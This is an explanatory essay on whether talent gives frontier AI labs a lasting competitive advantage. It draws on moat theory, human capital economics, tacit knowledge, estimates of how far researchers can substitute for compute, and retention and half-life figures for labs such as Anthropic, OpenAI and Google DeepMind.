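# Is talent a durable advantage for AI companies, and how long does it last?

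## What would make talent a durable moat?

In the AI industry, "talent" means the researchers and engineers who design AI models, train them and turn them into products. Companies compete hard for these employees, and people often credit a company's better models to its better talent. Even if that is right, it is unclear how long the advantage lasts, because employees can resign.

The companies concerned are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best performance available. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI groups inside Google and Meta. Their staff gather and filter data, try out ideas on small models, settle on a recipe, and then run it on a very large cluster of chips. Afterwards they train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, test it, and sell access to it. A full training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so much of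 the skill is in predicting from cheap experiments what will work in the full run.

Talent at an AI company includes people in several jobs. Research leads decide which ideas to try and which to use in the big training run. Research engineers implement the ideas and test whether they help. Infrastructure engineers keep tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together. Product builders turn trained models into products customers pay for, such as coding assistants.

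Some AI staff are harder to replace than others. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist argued that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab but not to Airbnb or Snap, where thousands of people could fill most roles. Lab work is closer to science, and many of the jobs may need a doctorate, which takes years. The essay also repeats an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. That estimate is anecdotal, and it concerns people who train models. The scarcity argument applies less to product builders, whose work is much closer to ordinary software engineering.

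### Moats and the conditions for a lasting advantage

A moat is an advantage that protects a company's profits because rivals cannot cheaply copy it, buy it or get around it. The investor Warren Buffett, who popularised the word, wrote in Berkshire Hathaway's letter to shareholders for 2007 that competitors will repeatedly attack any business "castle" that earns high returns, so a great business needs an enduring barrier, such as the lowest costs or a powerful brand. He ruled out industries prone to rapid and continuous change, reasoning that a moat which needs constant rebuilding "will eventually be no moat at all." He also ruled out businesses that depend on a star. A medical partnership led by the best brain surgeon in the area may earn a great deal, but it loses its moat when the surgeon leaves. Buffett expected the Mayo Clinic's moat to endure, though few people can name its chief executive.

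Talent at an AI lab fails that standard on two counts. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a London conference in May 2025 that models were becoming interchangeable commodities and that money was the labs' only barrier to competition. But Buffett was choosing shares to hold for decades. A three-year advantage would not interest him, but it could still decide which company leads in AI, so finer tests are useful.

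*Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991) is the usual starting point and a founding paper of what management scholars call the resource-based view. A resource here is anything a company can draw on, from a mine to a workforce. Barney gave four signs that a resource could support a lasting advantage: it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute.

Talent is valuable in this sense if better researchers lead to better models and better models lead to more profit. Evans doubted the second link. If customers treat the leading models as interchangeable, a brilliant research team adds little to its employer's profits, and the valuable people are the ones who build products on top of the models.

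A rare skill gives a company an advantage only if it is unevenly distributed among competitors. If 100 people in the world can do the work and five rival labs employ 20 of them each, the skill is extremely rare but gives none of the labs an edge over the other four. For the same reason, a talent advantage has to mean the extra research output a company gets from its people compared with rivals that have the same money and computing power.

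Talent is fairly hard to imitate. *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage* (Peteraf, 1993) brings together the reasons why some resources are hard to copy, and several apply to research teams. Outsiders often cannot tell which of a successful company's habits caused its success, a problem called causal ambiguity. Abilities that develop over years of shared work also take years to reproduce, and a rival cannot simply speed up the process. Talent is more vulnerable to substitution. A lab with less gifted researchers might make up the difference with more research compute (computing power for experiments and training, as opposed to serving customers), or with AI systems that do some of the research.

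Barney later added a condition about organisation. *The RBV*, a review of the criticisms of this theory, explains that the company must also be able to absorb and apply the resource. A company would fail this condition if its excellent researchers could not get chips for their experiments.

None of this addresses the main difficulty with talent, which is that employees can leave. Peteraf made imperfect mobility a separate requirement, meaning that a resource must be worth more to its current employer than to anyone else, or be impossible to trade. Her example is a brilliant, Nobel-winning scientist, who may be unique but without ties to the particular firm is "an unlikely source of sustainable advantage." She told managers to ask whether the scientist's productivity depends on a specific team, on managers who are unusually good with creative people, or on the firm's culture. If it does, the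 scientist is worth less to a rival.

Peteraf also required that competition for the resource be limited before the company acquired it, a condition that people discussing AI hiring tend to skip. If several equally rich companies all know that a location is valuable, they bid up its price until the expected profit is gone. The same holds for a researcher whose worth is obvious to every lab. A company gains most from people it recognised or trained before others saw what they could do.

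### General and firm-specific skill

Whether a skill ties a worker to an employer depends on where else it is useful. Economists still use the distinction Gary Becker drew in *Investment in Human Capital* (1964) between general and specific training. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms, while specific training raises it more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Most on-the-job training mixes the two.

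In AI, one general skill that any frontier lab can use is noticing early that a large training run is becoming unstable and knowing what to change. Firm-specific skills include knowing one lab's in-house training software well and knowing which colleague to call when part of the cluster fails. Most of that knowledge becomes worthless when the employee resigns.

A secret is different from a specific skill. A lab's undisclosed recipe for training a model would work about as well on a rival's chips, so knowledge of the recipe is general in Becker's terms, and only secrecy keeps rivals from using it.

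Becker's reasoning about who pays for training shows why general skill leaves with its owner. In a competitive labour market, a firm that raises someone's general productivity must then raise the wage by the same amount, or another firm will. It earns nothing on the training, so it will provide it only if the trainee bears the cost by accepting lower pay at the start. With specific skill the firm can earn a return, but it risks losing its investment if the worker quits, and a worker who had paid would risk the same loss if fired. Becker concluded that the two sides share both cost and return. In his notation:

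W = MP′ − (1 − a) × C

In Becker's model, the wage during training is W = MP′ − (1 − a)C, where MP′ is what the worker could have produced by spending that time on ordinary work, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the fraction of the later return that the firm collects. Suppose a new engineer could produce $500,000 of work in a year and the training costs $200,000. If the skill is wholly general, a is zero and the wage is $300,000. If the skill is specific and the firm will collect three-quarters of the return, the wage is $450,000. After training, the firm pays the generally skilled worker the market rate. It pays the specifically skilled worker somewhat more than other firms would, because it would lose its share of the return if that worker quit. Becker therefore predicted that people with more specific training quit less.

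His cautionary example was the American military, which paid for general training but then did not match civilian wages. It recruited easily for skilled jobs but had great trouble keeping people in them. Well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A lab is in the same position if it pays full salaries while its staff learn widely useful skills on its chips, and then lets its pay fall behind.

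*The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) showed that an employer may still have reason to pay for general training when it can also provide specific training, because each investment makes the other more worthwhile. Whether a skill is general or specific also depends on the market. Becker noted that a firm with hardly any competitors for its workers can treat almost any skill as specific, while firms in very competitive labour markets face a constant threat that rivals will hire their workers away. If only one company trained large models, the know-how would be useless anywhere else and would keep employees there. Each new lab with money to hire makes the same know-how more general, even if nobody's skills change.

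### Tacit knowledge

Labs can lose knowledge through publications, leaked documents and resignations. How much resignations matter depends on how much of that knowledge is tacit. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but have not written down, and it spreads mainly when people work together. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credited the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea into the study of science.

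The classic case is Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, which studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. Decades later, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained why everyone who relied on written articles had failed. Their devices looked like lasers but would not lase. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too. The articles didn't help with this because people had not understood that the length of the lead mattered.

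Tacit knowledge protects a lab against rivals who only read its papers, but not against a rival who hires someone with that knowledge. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how the frontier labs developed, describes such moves as a working channel between the labs. According to the study, the network of people at these organisations is small and dense, and the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model runs through OpenAI, which had itself drawn heavily on Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. A map of who worked where cannot measure how much know-how each person took with them, but it makes it hard to believe that the labs are isolated from one another.

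Companies can also try to record what employees know before they leave. The traditional method, asking experts to explain themselves, works badly because much of what they know is hard to put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer this unstated knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. If the method carries over to AI research, a lab would depend less on any one person staying, but the written know-how would be much easier to steal than a colleague's judgement.

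### Who keeps the gain

A talent advantage can be real and still be worth nothing to shareholders. Russell Coff made this argument about knowledge-based companies in general in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance* (1999). Economists call the extra earnings from a superior resource "rent", and Coff argued that the theory of competitive advantage had explained where rent comes from but not who gets it. Knowledge is a promising source of advantage because it is hard to imitate, but the insiders who hold it may have great bargaining power, especially against investors. If they use that power, they receive the rent as pay, and the company's profits look ordinary.

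The size of the effect depends on how much more a researcher is worth to her employer than to the closest rival. Suppose she adds $10 million a year at her present lab and would add $9 million at the rival. The rival can afford to offer her up to $9 million, so her employer can keep at most $1 million a year. If half of her value depended on in-house tools and colleagues, the best outside offer would be $5 million, leaving $5 million for her and her employer to divide. Peteraf compared this situation to a bargain between a single buyer and a single seller, where theory gives no definite answer about the split.

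*Who Profits from Brainpower?*, Coff's plain-language version in strategy+business, has more familiar examples. The six leads of the sitcom *Friends* negotiated their salaries jointly and got what they demanded, so most of the show's additional revenue went to them rather than the studio or network. Amazon hired away Wal-Mart's chief information officer, Richard Dalzell, by offering stock options worth millions of dollars. Wal-Mart sued and later settled. Companies can own some knowledge by patenting it or building it into software, but future breakthroughs still depend on what employees know. Coff wrote that investors should expect a fair return, while "key employees may keep the lion's share."

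The *Friends* case also shows a limit to the protection that firm-specific skill gives a company. A researcher who works best with particular colleagues is tied to the company only as long as those colleagues stay, so the tie doesn't protect the company if the whole group bargains or leaves together. AI staff have already bargained as a group. According to the Brookings essay, when one lab's board fired its chief executive, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him back.

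### Three durations

"How long does a talent advantage last?" can mean three things. The first is how long people stay, measured by the retention rate, which is the share of a group of employees still at the company after a stated period. The second is how long their knowledge stays private, from the day a team learns something to the day a rival can use it. The third is how long the technical lead lasts, measured in months until a competitor's model matches the company's own. People often infer one of these from another, but a hypothetical example shows why that is unsafe.

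Suppose Lab A employs 300 researchers, and 95 per cent of them are still there two years later. In January its staff discover a much better way to train models, and in February they release a model that uses it. In April one of the few leavers joins Lab B and explains the method, so the secret lasts only three months despite the high retention. Lab B is short of chips until the following winter and doesn't match Lab A's model until March, 13 months after the release. The chip shortage therefore keeps Lab A ahead for almost a year after Lab B learns the method.

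If Lab B had the chips from the start, it would train its model over the early summer and catch up in July, and the lead would shrink to five months although nobody else had resigned. If instead no one left Lab A and the method never got out, but a third lab reached the same performance in June by a different route, the lead would be four months.

Talent can still matter when each lead is short. Peteraf allowed for resources that are scarce in the short run but that a company renews and expands by using them. The standard example is knowledge built up by a group. If Lab A's researchers make another discovery of the same size every four months, Lab A can stay ahead for years even though each lead is very brief. How long the researchers stay then matters far more than how long any one discovery stays secret. This is also the kind of moat Buffett refused to count, because it needs constant rebuilding,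 and the researchers who rebuild it can ask for more money each time.

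## Do researchers decide who wins, or do computing power, money and products?

How long a talent advantage lasts matters only if talent makes a large difference to begin with, and people in the industry disagree about that. David Cahn, an investor, argued in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* in 2025 that talent had replaced computing power as the bottleneck in AI. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings essay, thinks the employees who build the models may hold more power than their famous chief executives. Neither set the argument out step by step, and some of the steps below are ones the conclusion needs rather than ones they wrote down:

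1. Ideas about how to build AI models spread quickly between companies, so no company can stay ahead for long on the ideas it already has.
2. Few people can find the next improvement to the best models.
3. Research compute is scarce, and the choice of experiments decides how much a company learns from it.
4. Strong researchers want to work with other strong researchers, so a company that has some can hire more.
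5. Therefore the company with the best researchers will tend to have the best models, and will go on having them.

Cahn and Bahat both invest in young AI companies, so they have a reason to like the idea that a small, brilliant group can beat a rival with far more chips. But researchers say much the same. According to Cahn, two American start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all claim that talent, rather than raw computing power, is what mainly sets them apart. Bahat spoke to staff at several labs, who confirmed the main argument of his essay. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's own account with data to May 2026, lists research taste and judgement among the things people still do better than Anthropic's models. These sources also have interests, since founders raise money on their reputations and employees earn more when employers think they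 are irreplaceable.

### Ideas leak, and researchers carry them

If rivals soon learn whatever a lab's researchers discover, hiring better researchers also helps the rivals. The best-known statement of this worry is an internal Google memo that leaked in 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* without naming its author, and said they disagreed with it. The press later identified the author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer.

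Sernau wrote that Google researchers were leaving for other companies so regularly that Google should assume its competitors knew everything it knew. He expected colleagues to ask why Google should share its work when OpenAI kept its own secret, and he answered that Google already shared everything with OpenAI through "the steady flow of poached senior researchers." He thought secrecy was pointless as long as that flow continued.

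Much of the memo is about people outside the big companies. In March 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had trained, leaked to the public, and within weeks academics and hobbyists were improving it. A technique called LoRA let them adapt the model in hours on consumer hardware by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. A team from several universities trained a version called Vicuna for about $300. A chart that Willison (2023) reproduced in *Leaked Google document* put Vicuna at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's score and Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93 per cent. Another AI model, GPT-4, assigned the scores, and Sernau himself called the method suspect.

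He concluded that open-source models would eventually surpass OpenAI's unless the company changed course. That has not happened, and the memo contains part of the reason. Meta had paid for LLaMA's original training, and Vicuna's makers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Both shortcuts depend on someone else having built a good model first, so they let followers catch up cheaply but don't show that followers can take the lead.

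Sernau's point about departing staff has held up better, and it weakens the case for talent as a durable advantage. Defenders of that case can argue that researchers matter a great deal because OpenAI caught up with Google partly by hiring Google's researchers. But if researchers can decide which lab leads, no lab can count on keeping its lead, because they can leave.

### Scarce people and good judgement

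Bahat's evidence that few people can extend the frontier is mostly how much those people are paid. According to his Brookings essay, standout researchers in early 2025 received packages of $5 million a year or more, far above normal pay in the technology industry. He weakens his case by conceding that company leaders control the budgets for training runs, so researchers can't do much without their approval, and that when employees resign because they cannot change a lab's direction, other people take their place, "often with similar ideas."

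Anthropic adds the more technical objection that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a lab can run at once and how quickly the results come back. Anthropic makes this point while arguing that AI systems can take over most of this work, which a later section discusses, but it also applies to human researchers. If most progress comes from many ordinary experiments, a lab needs chips and plenty of competent researchers more than it needs a genius.

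Yet according to the same document, people are still best at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Both claims can be true if these decisions take up few working hours but determine how a great deal of compute is used.

A great deal of compute depends on researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Most of the compute that labs buy for research and development goes on something other than the final run that produces a released model, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By an earlier Epoch AI estimate, most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. To take an invented figure, if better choices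 of experiment would have saved a tenth of the 2025 total, the saving would be $900 million, enough to pay 180 people $5 million each. Good researchers could therefore be worth very high pay even if their judgement is not much better than average, but none of these figures measures how much better it is.

The claim that strong researchers attract others has the least evidence behind it. It fits start-ups founded by groups of former OpenAI staff, such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But a famous team also attracts recruiters from rival companies. In the Sequoia Capital essay, Cahn compares the labs with sports teams but notes that athletes often have long contracts, whereas at an AI lab "anyone can be poached at any time." If good researchers reliably drew in more good researchers, Google should have extended its early lead. Instead, in 2023 one of its engineers wrote that it had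 no secret sauce.

### Capital, distribution and customers

Benedict Evans, the analyst who called capital the labs' only moat, told his audience that the four big cloud companies had spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and would spend more than $300 billion in 2025, Nolan reports. Evans saw no network effect that would make a model more useful to each customer as more people used it, and nothing else that would let one company take the whole market. He argued that DeepSeek proved the point. It had used open-source models and spent around $1.6 billion to build a model that could compete with the leaders, and he thought anyone with that kind of money could do the same.

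Access to capital goes a long way towards explaining which companies can compete. In Cahn's account, the cost of training had by mid-2024 reduced the field to five "finalists": OpenAI with Microsoft's backing, Anthropic with Amazon's, Google, Meta and xAI. Other labs folded. But if all five can raise enough money, we can't use funding to predict which of them will come first. Google and Meta had more money than almost anyone, and Cahn read their behaviour in 2025 as an admission that big clusters were not enough. The clearest example is Meta's spending on researchers, which has its own section below. It proves that Meta's management believed talent mattered, but not that they were right.

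Capital and talent also overlap, since a rich company can use its money to hire researchers. Evans could accept that researchers matter a great deal and still say that the durable advantage is having the money to pay them.

Another weakness of Cahn's version of the talent argument is that it depended on conditions when he wrote it. He wrote that talent had become the bottleneck because compute was becoming abundant. By 2026 that no longer looked right, as the title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* indicates. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic was looking for more chips to keep up with demand and rented some from SpaceX. Another good researcher is worth a lot to a lab with idle chips, but may be worth less than another chip when researchers are already waiting for chips.

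Evans expected the main competition to shift to products. In a blog post that Nolan quotes, he complained that the labs did not really have any, "just text boxes" and a connection that other companies could build on. On this argument, a company with millions of customers can offer them an adequate model and beat a lab that has a better model but must find customers from scratch. Customers who have fitted their work around one company's tools need time and money to switch, which economists call lock-in. Habit may also keep customers. Cahn saw signs of a "smile curve" in the use of ChatGPT, a pattern that usually means people who leave a product later return to it.

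Distribution has a clear advantage over talent as protection against competitors because customers don't leave when an engineer resigns. But its record in AI is mixed. Google owned the leading search engine, the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, yet Cahn still described it in 2025 as "under siege" over its products. Existing customers gave Google time to respond, but many of them still began using ChatGPT regularly.

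Products also depend on talent, because people have to design them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, became one of the most valuable products in the industry. If products decide who wins, a lab should worry more about losing the team behind such a tool than about losing the inventor of a training method, although product builders are usually easier to replace.

### What labs spend on staff and on compute

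Company budgets provide more concrete evidence. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, including pay in shares. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese labs that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are rougher because they come from press reports of the company's own optimistic projections in late 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
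|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on compute for research and training as on its entire staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. Anthropic spent at least 1.4 times as much, and probably more, because its staff figure includes every other cost. OpenAI also appears to spend more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025 it spent $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on running its models for users, against revenue of $6 billion.

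Compute costs far more than staff, but that doesn't mean it decides who wins. Two labs that each spend $5 billion on the same chips gain no advantage over each other. A small staff bill can even be a reason to spend more on hiring. If MiniMax had raised all its staff costs by half, its total expenses would have risen by about 8 per cent, while raising its compute spending on research and training by half would have added 23 per cent. A company in that position can try paying well over the market rate for better people at fairly low cost.

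Compute alone does not seem to decide which lab leads. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025," yet Second Thoughts reports a near-consensus among insiders, in late 2025 and early 2026, that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered.

The case is weaker evidence for talent than it looks, because the article attributes much of the difference to focus. OpenAI was also working on video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, while Anthropic concentrated on its models and on coding. A lab with average researchers and a clear plan could do well against a lab with better researchers that divides its attention. Management made those choices, so they aren't evidence of better researchers. Anthropic's success also led it to seek more chips, so its advantage, whatever its source, did not remove the need for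 them.

### Better algorithms or more compute?

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more from each unit of it. Researchers might claim credit for the second kind of gain, called algorithmic progress, and older measurements suggest it has been enormous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, cites one estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition system, fell 44-fold by 2019. Another estimate put the gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at around 22,000-fold. Critics have since questioned such figures because the companies with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

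Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

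Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and chips, so a lab cannot credit all of it to talent. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If a lab can advance the frontier without an exceptionally large training run, its researchers' ideas are the obvious explanation, which seems to support the talent argument strongly. But the final training run is only part of what a lab does with its chips, and in the same article Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI makes a similar point about GPT-5. OpenAI used less compute for its final training run than for that of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, but probably more for the whole project once experiments are included.

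Some ideas also need a lot of computing power to deliver most of their benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress has helped larger model builders more than smaller ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the paper's figures for the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the Transformer was worth roughly a 6-fold increase in compute. At 10^17 operations it was worth a 28-fold increase, and at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017, it was worth about 91-fold, by extrapolation. The same idea was therefore worth about 15 times more to a lab that could train at the largest of these scales than to one limited to the smallest.

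It is unclear how much this matters for the progress that labs now measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect doesn't distort their figures much, because companies probably check their algorithmic gains every few months and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. But he was asking whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, not whether a small lab can benefit from a good idea. A researcher who moves to a company with a tenth of the compute may still find that some of her best methods barely help there.

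Anthropic's public statements on compute deserve some caution. In a policy essay on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models, but it was urging democracies to protect their lead in compute. Kaplan's disclosure is more persuasive because it gives a figure for the company's own models.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

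Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab minimising its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits what the lab can produce. When σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

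The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is research output, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the original exponents no longer work, and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Take a lab with one unit of compute, one unit of labour and equal weights, so that γ is a half and output is 1. Now give it ten times the research labour and no more chips. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent inside the bracket is −1, so the bracket is the average of 1 and 0.1, which is 0.55, and output is 1 divided by 0.55, or about 1.8. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 10, about 3.2. At an elasticity of 2, the bracket is the average of 1 and 3.16, which is 2.08, and squaring it gives about 4.3. The gap widens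 as the lab adds more people:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the true figure is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers could only double the lab's output. Better-funded rivals could then beat a lab with brilliant researchers by buying chips it couldn't afford. If the figure is 2, a lab with a big enough advantage in people could overcome almost any shortage of chips.

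For years researchers had to assume a value for how easily compute can replace scientists. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a 2022 paper, set this elasticity of substitution at 1 and then tested how much its results depended on that choice. According to the paper, if scientists are harder to replace than it assumed, the best plan might involve investing more in them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own development without more chips, but the same elasticity is relevant to human researchers. They collected estimates of headcount, wages, compute and the price of compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations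 that each covered one company in one year. They assumed that every lab chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do, and looked at how the mix changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

In the baseline version, the second input is simply research compute. Labs increased their compute per employee much faster than the relative price changed, so the estimated elasticity was high, at 2.58. With that elasticity, ten times the labour in the worked example above would raise output about 4.6-fold.

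Their other version assumes that a lab learns most from experiments close to the size of its best models, which need more compute as those models grow. The second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, multiplied by a factor for how well its staff can learn from smaller trials. A unit of compute became cheaper over these years, but a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, ten times the labour adds nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

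One dataset thus implies both that researchers can replace compute quite easily and that they cannot replace it at all. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two conclusions. They note that the baseline estimate rests on better data, but also that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed it. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The baseline estimate varied with the data and method. Using only DeepMind's data, which includes the most reliable wages, they got 2.30 for the baseline version and −0.01 for the experiments version. The baseline estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make people and compute mild complements. The estimates from the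 experiments version all stayed close to zero or below it.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much compute on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates instead that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and experiments. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second "could be badly wrong", because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, as part of the outcome, which makes an almost perfect fit less impressive.

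Later work has not settled the matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also assumes an elasticity from 0 to 1, but it relates different research tasks to each other, not researchers to experiments. Tadepalli uses "compute" to mean the chips that run automated researchers. He cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute for experiments is the real bottleneck, and leaves a full account to future research.

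Looser evidence appeared in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described an analysis by METR, an outside group, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) compared this with informal staff reports that internal AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. If labour really grew twelvefold and progress only doubled, something else was limiting progress, and O'Shei argues that it was cluster time, power and clean data. In the equal-weights formula with fixed compute, those two numbers would imply an elasticity of about 0.55, but they are much too rough for that to count as a measurement. Anthropic was adding chips during the year, employees are poor judges of their own productivity,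 and METR noted that the public version of its analysis leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative.

Even a precise elasticity would not capture differences in researchers' quality, which the talent argument depends on. Whitfill and Wu count employees, including operations and product staff, and treat them all as equally good. Their estimates therefore describe what a lab gets from more people, while Cahn and Bahat are talking about better people. Better researchers might do the work of several average ones, in which case they count as extra labour and meet the same limits, but they might also get more out of each chip.

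The experiments version represents that skill with the factor for learning from small trials. Suppose two labs each have enough research compute for one experiment the size of their best model. A lab whose staff can reliably predict full-scale results from trials a thousandth of that size can run 1,000 of them, while a lab whose staff can only trust trials a hundredth of that size can run 100. The first lab gets ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips, which would matter most when adding ordinary researchers achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu treat the factor as a fixed number, so their data can't be used to measure how much labs differ in this skill.

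## How often do researchers change companies, and where do they go?

A lab benefits from a good researcher only while she works there. Frontier labs rarely publish their staff turnover, so outsiders estimate it from LinkedIn profiles and other public information. Most figures in the press come from two firms. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how long employees stay. Zeki Data, a British company that sells data on technical talent, compared how many people join each lab with how many leave.

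### How long employees stay

SignalFire measured the share of each lab's hires who still worked there two years after joining. It was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

Press coverage changed the definition. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gave 80 per cent as the rate for "employees hired over the last two years", which would include people who had joined the month before. On average, people in this group would have had only about a year to leave, so the same 80 per cent would mean staff were leaving about twice as fast.

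The rates are easier to compare as half-lives. A half-life here is the time until half of a group has left, and calculating one requires the assumption that people leave at a constant rate. If a share S remains after two years, then:

half-life = 2 × ln(0.5) / ln(S)

For Anthropic, S is 0.80, which gives a half-life of 2 × 0.693 / 0.223, or about 6.2 years. Under the definition used in the press, it would be about three years.

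| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 6.2 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 5.6 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 3.5 years |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% | 3.1 years |

The gap of 13 percentage points between Anthropic and OpenAI produces a large difference in estimated half-life. Anthropic's 6.2-year figure is an extrapolation, because the company was only about four years old. In many jobs, people are more likely to leave early on than after they have settled in. If that is true at the labs, the actual half-lives are longer than these estimates.

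The team behind DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, provides a rough check over a longer period. The AlphaFold2 paper was published in July 2021, and by August 2026, 13 of its 29 named authors had left DeepMind, according to Zeki's count. A half-life of 5.6 years would predict about 14 departures in that time, so the team seems to have broken up at about DeepMind's normal rate. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), however, describes these departures as heavy losses.

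SignalFire's figures also cover all employees, not just researchers. Its next annual report (SignalFire, 2026) found that recruiters and other human-resources staff, finance staff and lawyers together made up about 17 per cent of the workforce at six frontier labs. The Meta figure is especially uninformative about AI because it covers the whole company, as Meta's AI group has no LinkedIn profile of its own. People also update their profiles late or get dates wrong, and the retention rates don't distinguish resignations from dismissals.

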